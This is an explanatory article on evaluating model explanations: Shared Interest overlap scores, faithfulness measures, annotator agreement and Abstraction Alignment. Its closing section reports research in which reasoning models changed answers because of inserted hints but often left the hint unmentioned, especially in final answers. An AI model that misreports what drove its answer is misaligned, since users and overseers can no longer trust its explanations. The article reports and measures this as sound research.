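Suppose the developer computes an attribution for each of her 872 film-review sentences. If people have also marked the words that justify each label, she can use Shared Interest, which Boggust and colleagues developed at MIT and IBM, instead of checking every sentence by eye. It measures how much the words that matter to the model overlap with the words people marked. She can then sort the whole dataset by this overlap and start with, for example, the correct predictions for which none of the marked words mattered.

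An early demonstration covered only images. The text examples in the full paper are beer reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where users rate a beer's appearance, aroma and other aspects separately, from 0 to 5 stars. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1. Their dataset has about 1.58 million reviews, averaging 145 words. For 994 of the reviews, people marked which sentences discuss which aspect. A separate model predicts each rating from the full text, so the aroma model has to find the relevant sentence or two in a review that is mostly about other things.

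### Three measures of overlap

Let *G* be the set of words that people marked and *S* the salient set, the words whose attribution passes a chosen cut-off. Boggust and colleagues call *G* the "ground truth" and define three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{GTC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|}\qquad \mathrm{SC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|}$$

Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of marked words that are salient. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of salient words that are marked. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words that are both marked and salient, divided by the number that are marked, salient or both. In machine learning terms, GTC is recall, SC is precision and IoU is the Jaccard index.

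For example, a review might have 20 marked words and 10 salient words, with 8 words in both sets. Since 8 of the 20 marked words are salient, GTC is 0.40. Since 8 of the 10 salient words are marked, SC is 0.80. There are 22 words in at least one of the sets, so IoU is 8/22, or 0.36.

The third score follows from the other two. The union contains |*G*| + |*S*| − |*G* ∩ *S*| words, and dividing this by the number of shared words gives 1/IoU. When the sets overlap, therefore,

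$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{GTC}}+\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{SC}}-1}$$

For the example, this is 1/(2.5 + 1.25 − 1), which is 0.36 again. When the sets don't overlap, all three scores are zero. IoU is convenient for sorting because it is high only when both other scores are high, but it adds no information beyond those two scores.

IoU also loses some information. If people marked 10 words and the attribution method picked out 20, with 8 in common, IoU would still be 0.36, but GTC and SC would swap values. Most of the salient words would then lie outside the marked sentence, which is a different finding from a model that skips more than half of that sentence.

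### Chance levels and ceilings

A score is hard to judge without knowing what randomly chosen words would score. In the example review, 20% of the words are marked, so 10 random words would include 2 marked ones on average. GTC would then average 0.10, SC 0.20 and IoU about 0.07. For a review of *n* words, the chance level is |*S*|/*n* for GTC and |*G*|/*n* for SC. The 8 shared words in the example are well above chance, since 10 random words would include 8 or more marked ones only about once in 42,000 tries.

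An SC of 0.80 would be much less impressive in a review with 70 marked words, where random words would average 0.70. None of the three formulas adjusts for this, so sorting by SC will tend to put reviews with long annotations near the top. Subtracting the chance level from each score would be a simple correction.

IoU is also limited when *S* has fewer words than *G*. Its maximum is then |*S*|/|*G*|, reached when every salient word is marked. With 10 salient and 20 marked words, IoU can't exceed 0.50.

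The limit is tighter for Sufficient Input Subsets, which looks for a small group of words that preserves the prediction on its own. When Carter and colleagues applied it to aroma ratings, the median subset contained 3.9% of the review, or about 6 words in a review of average length. In one of Boggust and colleagues' examples, people marked 29 words about aroma. Six salient words could reach an IoU of at most 0.21 with that annotation, even if they were exactly the words a careful reader would pick. The annotators marked whole sentences, including words like "the" and "is", so a low IoU may reflect only a difference in length.

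### Turning scores into a set of words

Sufficient Input Subsets returns a set of words directly. LIME and Integrated Gradients return a score for every word, so the user has to decide which words count as salient. Boggust and colleagues make this decision in two ways.

One way to choose the parts that matter is to apply a cut-off to the scores alone. The user might keep every part that scores more than one standard deviation above the average, or a fixed number of top-scoring parts. For images, the researchers kept the five regions that LIME scored highest for the predicted class. This method is quick, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen parts would be enough to produce the prediction.

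The other way is to hide the whole text and restore the words in order of their attribution, rerunning the model until it confidently makes its original prediction from the restored words alone. Boggust and colleagues used this method for the beer reviews, with models and salient sets from earlier work by Carter and colleagues.

Boggust and colleagues describe the stopping point as 85% confidence, but these models predict a rating, not a confidence. For aroma, Carter and colleagues had set the thresholds at a predicted rating of at least 0.85 for strongly positive predictions and at most 0.45 for strongly negative ones. A review with a predicted rating of 0.6 meets neither condition and gets no salient set. The five predictions that Boggust and colleagues quote for individual beer reviews (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3) fit these thresholds. Their analysis probably leaves out reviews with middling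 predicted ratings.

The choice of cut-off can change the result completely. Suppose an attribution method ranks all 100 words of the example review, and the user decides how many to keep:

| Words kept | Marked words among them | GTC | SC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

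Every row uses the same model, review and attributions. With 5 words, the model seems to rely on a small part of the marked text, while with 60 it seems to rely on nearly all of it and a lot of other text.

In their appendices, Boggust and colleagues advise users to compare only scores from the same attribution method and cut-off rule. They also advise against keeping a fixed share of the words when annotations vary widely in length. If *S* is always 10% of the text, a review with a long annotation will have a low GTC and IoU.

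Switching the attribution method can change the size of the salient set even if the stopping rule stays the same. When Carter and colleagues ranked words by Integrated Gradients, they needed a median of 7.7% of the text to preserve an aroma prediction, about twice as much as with their own method. For an average review with 29 marked words, that raises the highest possible IoU from about 0.2 to nearly 0.4. A user who switched methods might conclude that the model agreed better with people, although only the size of the salient set had changed.

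Lei and colleagues compared methods that selected similar amounts of text, so that none could improve its score by selecting only the few words it ranked highest. Their model selects some words from a review and predicts the rating from those words alone. They measured the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect, which is the same quantity as SC. For appearance, the share was 96% for their model, 81% for a model that used attention weights and 38% for a simple classifier based on word pairs. All three selected 13% or 14% of the text.

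### The eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues combine these scores with whether the prediction was right. They sorted and read examples from several image and text models, noted what kept recurring, and refined the definitions on further datasets. The result was eight patterns, shown here with their examples from the aroma model:

| Pattern | Prediction | Overlap | Beer-review example |
|---|---|---|---|
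| Human aligned | Correct | High IoU | Almost every word about aroma is salient, and the model correctly predicts 0.9 |
| Sufficient subset | Correct | High SC, low GTC | "Complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla", from 29 marked words, are enough for a positive prediction |
| Sufficient context | Correct | Low IoU | The salient word is "zilch", which is about taste, and the prediction is negative |
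| Context dependent | Correct | High GTC, low SC | "Rich" and "smells" are salient, along with "nutty", "cocoa" and "almond" from outside the marked text |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | Almost all the marked words are salient, but the model predicts 0.9 and the reviewer gave 0.6 |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | "Vague" and "odor", from a 12-word sentence, lead to 0.3 instead of 0.6 |
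| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | "Metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome", from other sentences, lead to 0.4 instead of 0.7 |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | The aroma sentence and nearby words such as "impressive" lead to 0.9 instead of 0.6 |

The patterns can help an analyst decide what to check next. For example, a confuser may have a questionable label. The sentence about aroma in that example is clearly favourable, so a reader might also have expected a rating higher than 0.6. In one of the image examples, the model classified a picture labelled "moped" as "motor scooter", which is barely an error.

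Sufficient context often indicates a correlation in the data. A word about taste can help predict aroma because people who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.635 between the ratings for different aspects. Carter and colleagues trained their models on a version of the data processed to reduce these correlations, yet "zilch" still determined an aroma prediction.

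A sufficient subset is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored useful evidence, or the annotators may have marked words that provide none. In the 29-word example, "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla" look like a reasonable summary of the marked text. In an image of a tractor, however, only the tyre was salient, and a model that recognises tractors by their tyres could easily fail on other vehicles.

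The scores don't justify some of the names. If the user formed *S* by applying a cut-off to the scores, nobody has checked that a "sufficient" subset is sufficient for the prediction. The stopping rule for the beer reviews includes this check, but by that rule "vague" and "odor" are also sufficient for the model's wrong prediction. Similarly, "distractor" implies that "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" caused the error. A developer could test this by hiding those words and rerunning the model. The name would be justified if the predicted rating rose from 0.4 towards 0.7.

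Dividing predictions into correct and wrong also needs care when the model predicts a number. Boggust and colleagues counted a beer prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating, a range half a star wide. On the 994 annotated reviews, the aroma model's mean squared error was 0.021, or a typical error of about 0.14, so many predictions probably counted as wrong, some of them narrowly. For a review rated 0.7, predictions of 0.76 and 0.4 both count as wrong. Sorting the wrong predictions by the size of the error would put the most serious ones first.

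In their appendices, Boggust and colleagues use images of vehicles to show an example of every pattern for each of six attribution methods. These examples show that the patterns aren't peculiar to one method. But almost any method would probably produce at least one example of each pattern on a large and varied set of images, so the share of images that fit each pattern would be more informative.

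### Where the patterns overlap

Some examples fit two of Shared Interest's eight categories, and others fit none. MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* (2022) is therefore not strictly accurate in describing the method as sorting each decision into one of the eight.

IoU can never exceed GTC or SC, since the union of two sets is at least as large as either of them. A correct prediction with high SC and low GTC therefore also has a low IoU, so it meets the definitions of both sufficient subset and sufficient context. The descriptions of these two categories contradict each other, because the salient words in a sufficient subset come from the marked text, while sufficient context is supposed to mean that the model used evidence from outside that text.

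In the review with "chocolate" and "vanilla", only 4 of the 29 marked words are salient, so its IoU is at most 0.14. The review may also count as sufficient context, depending on the threshold the user sets for "low".

In screenshots of the prototype, the ranges selected for sufficient subsets among the beer reviews are 0.7 to 1.0 for SC and 0.0 to 0.3 for GTC. For sufficient context among images of skin lesions, the selected range is 0.0 to 0.1 for IoU. If these limits applied to the same dataset, the review with 4 salient words would fall just outside the range for sufficient context. But a review whose only salient word was "beautiful", in a marked sentence of 12 words, would fit both patterns, with an SC of 1.00 and a GTC and IoU of 0.08.

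Boggust and colleagues recommend choosing "high" and "low" values from the distribution of scores, so thresholds that suit one dataset may not suit another. The paper and its appendices give no rule for classifying examples that fit two definitions. This ambiguity also affects context-dependent predictions, because low SC makes IoU low too, and all the corresponding patterns among wrong predictions.

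The 100-word review from earlier has the opposite problem. Its GTC of 0.40 and SC of 0.80 fall outside the ranges for a sufficient subset, and its IoU of 0.36 is neither clearly high nor below 0.1, so a user who looks only at the named patterns would never see the review.

Both problems are simple to fix. If the sufficient context and distractor categories required both a low GTC and a low SC, a review whose salient words were all marked could no longer qualify for either. The developer could also plot GTC against SC, with one dot per review, coloured by whether the model's prediction was correct. The four kinds of overlap would appear in the four corners, and the reviews in between would remain visible.

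### A session with an author of Sufficient Input Subsets

Boggust and colleagues built one prototype for reviews and another for images. Menus at the top let the user choose a dataset and an attribution method, sort by one of the scores, and filter by label or prediction. The left side shows the list of patterns and a chart of how each score is distributed, and the rest of the screen shows the matching examples. The review prototype highlights marked words in yellow and salient words in orange, and shows the three scores, the label and the prediction beside each review.

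The researchers tried the review prototype with one of the developers of Sufficient Input Subsets. In a 45-minute conversation, they went through the patterns for the model that predicts appearance ratings. The researchers asked open-ended questions, and the participant decided what to look at. The models and the salient words came from the participant's own earlier project, in which the team had "skimmed through a big file" of unsorted reviews.

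The participant first noticed that most reviews had a high SC, meaning that nearly all the salient words were in sentences about appearance. This was reassuring. The original team had calculated an equivalent measure. Many of the salient words, such as "red", "copper" and "head", were specific to how a beer looks.

However, the sufficient subsets included correct predictions that depended on the single word "beautiful". The participant thought general praise shouldn't be enough to separate appearance from the other aspects. Similar words also led to wrong predictions.

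The participant could not have found this problem from the reviews' scores alone, because SC is 1.00 if "beautiful" is in the marked sentence, just as it is for "copper". They found it by reading reviews that the tool had grouped together. A developer could test the suspicion by moving "beautiful" into a sentence about taste and checking whether the predicted rating for appearance stays high.

The participant had already seen single positive words lead to high ratings, but had not noticed particular ones like "beautiful" as quickly. Carter and colleagues had reported in their original paper that one type of network often based its aroma predictions on general praise like "delicious" and "very nice". They thought that another type, which reads the words in order, picked up combinations more relevant to aroma. The network in the session was of this second type, but it predicted appearance,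 and it too could depend on general praise.

The session's clearest discovery was that some reviews had incomplete or incorrect annotations. The participant found them under sufficient context, where the salient words and the marked words didn't overlap, and had never noticed any in the earlier work. Sorting by disagreement is a sensible way to find such errors, because if the annotators missed a sentence about appearance, a model that correctly uses the sentence will score zero. But it finds only the errors that produce disagreement. If annotators wrongly marked a sentence and the model relied on it too, the review would look human aligned.

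### A session with a dermatologist

The other participant was a dermatologist, who used the image prototype for 30 minutes to judge a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. Boggust and colleagues had trained the model, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malignant and on benign lesions, was 82.2%. The human annotation was the outline of the lesion, and the salient set was the five regions that LIME ranked highest.

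The researchers showed the dermatologist examples of each pattern, and the dermatologist commented and suggested where to look next. Malignant lesions in the human-aligned group gave the dermatologist a good first impression of the model. In the context-dependent group, the model also relied on skin around the lesion. The dermatologist found this interesting because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge, though a non-expert might have counted it against the model. The dermatologist was somewhat concerned by the sufficient subset group, where the model sometimes ignored parts of a lesion with meaningful signs of cancer.

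The images in the "sufficient context" and "distractor" categories changed the dermatologist's mind. A screenshot of the sufficient context category shows ten correctly classified images of benign lesions, all with salient regions completely outside the lesion. Nine of the images contain purple, green or blue objects next to the lesion, and the salient regions are mostly on these objects. In this dataset, such objects appear only in benign images, so they reliably predict the label, but in a clinic they could just as easily appear next to a melanoma. The dermatologist could accept a few such cases but not as many as the tool displayed, and concluded, "I would discard the model."

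This was probably a sound decision, although the session doesn't prove it. Boggust and colleagues report the dermatologist's reaction to the number of these images, but not the number itself. The ten images in the screenshot don't show how common the problem is, because the user had filtered for correct benign predictions and sorted them by ascending IoU. Dividing the number of images in which a coloured object is salient by the total number of images would give the problem's frequency.

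The fixed number of salient regions may also exaggerate the problem. If a small lesion fits inside one of LIME's regions, at least four of the five salient regions must lie elsewhere, no matter how the model works. The fixed number can't explain the ten images in which no salient region touched the lesion. For those, the best check would be to cover the coloured object and rerun the model, or to paste a coloured object next to a malignant lesion and see whether the prediction becomes "benign".

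### What two participants can establish

A single participant is enough to show that something is possible. One researcher found faulty annotations that had gone unnoticed in earlier work on the same reviews, so sorting by overlap can reveal errors that an experienced person has missed. One doctor without a background in machine learning understood the displays well enough to form an opinion of a model and explain it.

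Two participants are too few to show how often this would happen. Even if they had been a random sample of potential users, two successes out of two would be compatible, by the Wilson interval, with a true success rate as low as 34%. They weren't a random sample. One had helped invent an attribution method the tool uses, and both explored the tool while talking with its builders, which may have made them more positive.

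The sessions also had no comparison group. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the dermatologist might not have discovered the model's reliance on background objects by looking at random images. That is plausible, but no second dermatologist spent half an hour with random images to test it. If coloured objects were salient in 20% of images, a person who looked at 20 random images with the salient regions highlighted would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one such case. If they were salient in only 2%, the chance would be 33%, and sorting would help a lot.

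Boggust told MIT News that the dermatologist had made "a confident decision" in about half an hour. Researchers can easily observe confidence and speed in a session like this, but not whether the decision was correct. To test correctness, they would need several models with known faults, some without, and enough participants to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

### Ranking classes by a region the user marks

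Boggust and colleagues also built an interface that doesn't need existing annotations. The user marks part of an image, and the program computes a separate salient set for every class that the model can predict. It then ranks the classes by how well their salient sets match the marked region. The researchers demonstrated this themselves, without outside participants, on a model with 1,000 classes and a photograph of a man and an otterhound sitting in front of a rock wall:

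| Marked region | Three best-matching classes |
|---|---|
| The dog's head and body | Leonberg, Great Pyrenees, malamute |
| The dog's nose | Saluki, Old English sheepdog, Sealyham terrier |
| The man's hat | Sombrero, cowboy hat, bonnet |
| The man's hand | Cleaver, notebook, space bar |
| The rock wall | Cliff, cliff dwelling, promontory |

The model has no class for hands, but people often hold cleavers and notebooks in photographs. The match suggests that the model may associate hands with these objects, and the researchers recommend investigating this further. Covering the hand in pictures of cleavers would show whether the model depends on it.

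The ranking orders classes by how well their salient sets overlap with the marked region, so a class can come first even if the model considers it very unlikely. When the dog's head and body were marked, the correct label, "otterhound", wasn't among the top three.

The same idea could work for text if the model has many classes, as in a program that routes customers' messages to one of 50 departments. A user could mark "my card hasn't arrived" and see which departments the phrase matches best. It would be less useful for the film classifier, which has only two classes. The researchers used the size of the gradients but not their sign. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradients are therefore the same size, so "positive" and "negative" would always tie.

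Keeping the sign of each attribution would break the tie, and LIME provides signed attributions without gradients. If a service returns a score for every class, each altered copy of a message provides data for all 50 departments. A customer with only black-box access could therefore rank the departments with about as many queries as it takes to explain one prediction.

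## What agreement with human annotations does and does not show

Shared Interest compares the salient words with the words human annotators marked. A developer who reads the result as a comparison between a model's reasoning and a person's has to assume that the model relied on the salient words and that people use the marked words to decide. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can fail.

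An "attribution method" could highlight every word in a dictionary of positive and negative terms without ever running the film-review classifier. Its highlights would overlap heavily with human annotations for most reviews, because people mark much the same words. The overlap would stay high even if the classifier relied entirely on directors' names.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The dictionary's highlights are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think such an explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences, because it gives people no reason to doubt it. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*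 (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

Overlap with human annotations measures plausibility. A developer therefore shouldn't choose an attribution method for its high overlap, since a dictionary lookup that doesn't use the model might score highest.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that the dictionary would fail. They replace a trained model's parameters with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and recompute the attributions. The parameters store what the model has learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change when they do. For a linear model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

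In another version of the test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, train a new model and compare its attributions with the original model's. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, some popular attribution methods for images, including Guided Backpropagation, turned out not to depend on the model's parameters or its training data.

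That verdict may have been too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Its tests used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and a separate model trained to predict each one. Guided Backpropagation passed, highlighting the object that determined the label. This design is also more informative, because the researchers know which part of the image should matter. For text, a developer could insert into the training data a made-up word that determines the label, then check whether the attribution method highlights it.

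Passing a randomisation test shows only that an attribution depends on the model. Leave-one-out is almost certain to pass because it calculates its scores from the model's outputs, but it can still miss words that duplicate each other. The tests also require access to the model's parameters or training process.

### ERASER's two scores

A user with only prediction scores can still check whether the highlighted words affect the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets with human annotations, define two measures for this. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's score for the class it predicts from text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words:

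$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much the score drops when only those words remain, so a low value is good, despite the name.

In the "not good" example from the section on attribution, the model's score for "negative" was 0.9 for the full phrase, 0.6 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "good" alone and 0.5 for the empty text.

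| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| "good" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

Highlighting both "not" and "good" gives perfect sufficiency, but only half the comprehensiveness of highlighting "not" alone. Deleting "not" leaves "good", which pushes the model towards the opposite class, while deleting both words makes the two classes equally likely. A high comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't show that the highlights include everything the model used.

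DeYoung and colleagues applied several attribution methods to the same classifier of long film reviews. They measured agreement with human annotations by how highly each method ranked the marked words, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other two scores, they averaged the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%:

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
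|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with people only slightly more than random scores did, yet it was best on both measures of faithfulness. Attention weights agreed with people most, so a developer who chose a method by agreement would have picked them. Agreement and faithfulness don't always conflict. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME came first on all three measures.

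These measures probably favour LIME somewhat, because both LIME and the measures test a word's importance by deleting it. The measures also run the model on fragments unlike anything in its training data. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, says it is still open and notes that different measures can lead to different conclusions.

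Boggust and colleagues reply that Shared Interest works with any attribution method, so its scores will become more accurate as the methods improve. They also regard faithfulness as a separate problem, since even a perfect method would explain only one input at a time. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps a developer decide whether to believe the current scores. She can calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency with two extra queries per review, or 1,744 for her 872 reviews.

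### How much annotators disagree

Even perfect attributions would need something reliable to compare them with. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of words on which two people agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose two people each mark 20 words in a 100-word review and have 15 in common. They agree on 90 words, counting those that neither marked. They would agree on about 68 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The IoU of their two sets is 15/25, or 0.60. A model whose salient words matched one annotator's exactly would therefore score only 0.60 against the other's.

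In ERASER, average kappa ranged from 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles to 0.85 for fact-checking, and was 0.71 for film reviews. The fact-checking figure comes from only 24 documents. Some of these figures are probably too high, because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks.

Agreement can be much lower on harder material. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked three people to mark evidence for and against claims about climate change. The annotators' average kappa was 0.36. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, but no place or period was given, so the annotators had to guess which evidence was relevant.

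Agreement also depends on the instructions annotators were given. In some of ERASER's datasets, annotators marked whole sentences, as they did for the beer reviews. Annotators of its film reviews didn't originally have to mark all the evidence, so a model could lose points for using a good phrase that nobody had marked. In a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, annotators marked the attacks, which left little or nothing to mark in harmless comments. If a comment had no marked words, calculating Shared Interest's ground truth coverage would require dividing by zero. IoU would be zero, so a correctly classified harmless comment would count as "sufficient context".

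Annotations may also differ from the information people use to decide. Boggust and colleagues point out that an outline of a dog shows where the dog is, but a person may need to see only its face to recognise it. To recognise a black disc as a hockey puck, a person may need to see the ice rink around it.

### Whether the marked words are enough for a model

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied the two faithfulness measures to the human annotations themselves. They used six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. The words annotators marked often weren't enough to reproduce the model's prediction. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model.

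Annotators' omissions caused some of the failures. In a passage about the album *No Way Out*, the marked words did not include the album's title, which the model needed to confirm the release date. In an abusive comment, an annotator marked one insult but missed another, so deleting the marked one hardly changed the prediction.

Other failures came from the model or the measure. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second. The annotators correctly marked these two words as the contradiction, but the model couldn't recognise the contradiction from those words alone. In another, an empty annotation got an almost perfect sufficiency score because the model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting both scores for the model's output on an empty input.

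They also measured RoBERTa's accuracy when given only the marked words. By this standard, the annotations were good for fact-checking, reading comprehension and long film reviews, where removing the irrelevant text sometimes even raised accuracy. They were poor for personal attacks and for short film-review snippets like the developer's. The snippet annotations may have done poorly partly because an algorithm derived them from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

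These results limit what an overlap score can mean. If a salient set must be enough to produce the prediction, and the words that annotators marked aren't enough, the two sets can't be identical, so a perfect IoU is impossible for that model and sentence. Carton and colleagues conclude that human annotations "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

### Explaining low and high scores

A low overlap score can have several causes, and each calls for a different response:

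| Cause | Possible example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a spurious correlation | Coloured objects next to benign skin lesions | Cover or move the object and rerun the model |
| The annotation is wrong or incomplete | An unmarked sentence about a beer's appearance | Ask another person to annotate the review without seeing the first marks |
| The model uses a legitimate cue that people missed | Skin just beyond a lesion's visible edge | Ask an expert, then test the cue on data from other hospitals |
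| The attribution is unfaithful | Highlighted words that don't affect the prediction | Hide those words and see whether the score changes |

The legitimate cue is the hardest to confirm. The dermatologist noted that the skin around a lesion may contain cancerous cells, but the model might equally have picked up a difference in lighting between clinics. Hiding the skin would show whether the model uses that region, but not whether it uses a legitimate cue there.

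A high score can also mislead, because overlap measures which words matter to the model, not how it combines them. A film classifier that just counts "n't" as a negative word would still get "The film isn't good" right. Its salient words would match the ones a person would mark, so Shared Interest would classify the prediction as human aligned. Only a rewrite such as "The film isn't bad" would reveal the problem, so the developer should test some of her high-scoring sentences this way too.

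### Comparing confusions with a hierarchy of concepts

A later method by Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), *Abstraction Alignment*, needs neither attributions nor marked words. It compares a model's uncertainty with a hierarchy of concepts that people have already agreed on. The idea is that a model that has learned human categories should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles.

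The program places each possible answer in the hierarchy and adds up the probabilities from the bottom. If a model gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to three kinds of tree, it gives 1.0 to "tree". A measure called abstraction match records how much of the uncertainty disappears at the higher level:

$$M=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\big[H_i(\text{specific level})-H_i(\text{general level})\big],\qquad H=-\sum_v v\log v$$

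*D* is the set of inputs and *v* is the probability of each concept at a level. For the three trees, moving up a level reduces the entropy *H* from 1.37 bits to zero. If the same probabilities belonged to an elephant, a mushroom and a tree, the entropy would stay at 1.37 bits. Two other measures record how often the model confuses a given pair of concepts and how often it prefers one part of the hierarchy to another.

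The language-model experiment used five versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all small and old by current standards. They filled in blanks such as "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in ___". An existing benchmark compares the probabilities of one specific answer, "Alberta", and one general answer, "Canada". Boggust and colleagues used WordNet, a large database of word relationships, to compare all the answers at least as specific as "Alberta" with all the more general ones. The table gives the share of sentences for which the model preferred the specific side:

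| Model and comparison | Occupation | Location | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, one answer on each side | 72% | 42% | 57% |
| BERT-large, all answers on each side | 82% | 97% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2, one answer on each side | 57% | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-2, all answers on each side | 52% | 45% | 98% |

The researchers conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers. This fits BERT and RoBERTa, but GPT-2 showed no such preference when the answer was an occupation or a location. They also found that models often gave a wrong answer a higher probability than any correct one. BERT-large gave a correct occupation, at any level of specificity, a higher probability than every wrong one in only 1.2% of sentences. But this measure compares the most probable correct word with the most probable wrong word, and the wrong words had a large advantage because they covered every other occupation.

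Three language-model researchers explored the results in an interactive display. In one example, the model wrongly predicted that a composer was a photographer, but all of its probability was on kinds of artist. A standard benchmark would have counted this as just an error. The display also showed less sensible confusions, such as between lawyers and painters. The researchers suspected the training data was responsible, but this study didn't test that.

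Abstraction Alignment needs the model's probabilities for a large number of possible answers, which many commercial services don't return. It also reveals little when a model is confident and correct, because there is no confusion to analyse. And it depends on a human reference hierarchy that may not suit the task. In an image experiment, the model confused sharks with whales and dolphins. This was a serious confusion under the hierarchy because sharks are fish while whales and dolphins are mammals, but the animals look alike in small, blurry pictures.

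### Asking the model for its reasons

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text showed what determined the answer, a developer could compare it directly with human annotations instead of computing attributions, and she would need nothing from the model except the text.

One common test inserts a hint into a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.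 The exact rates also depend on the classification method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They tested three small models whose reasoning usually omitted the hint. In many settings, replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had affected the answer. When they generated 16 responses for the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once. Generating more responses hardly helped for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. The distinction is sound, but it does little to help a developer who reads one response and needs to know about the factor it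 left out.

Reading the reasoning also doesn't reveal which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small models at each step of a maths solution and generated 50 continuations to estimate how likely the final answer had become. In one solution, two steps both began by suspecting a mistake and looked equally important. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that, for most of the tested models, the intermediate steps remained very similar even when the model gave opposite answers to the same question.

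The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps another model predict what the first one will do on a similar input. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

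If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 out of a possible 0.3, or 33%. This figure ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' own explanations were also more useful than explanations of the same answers written by other models, including some stronger ones.

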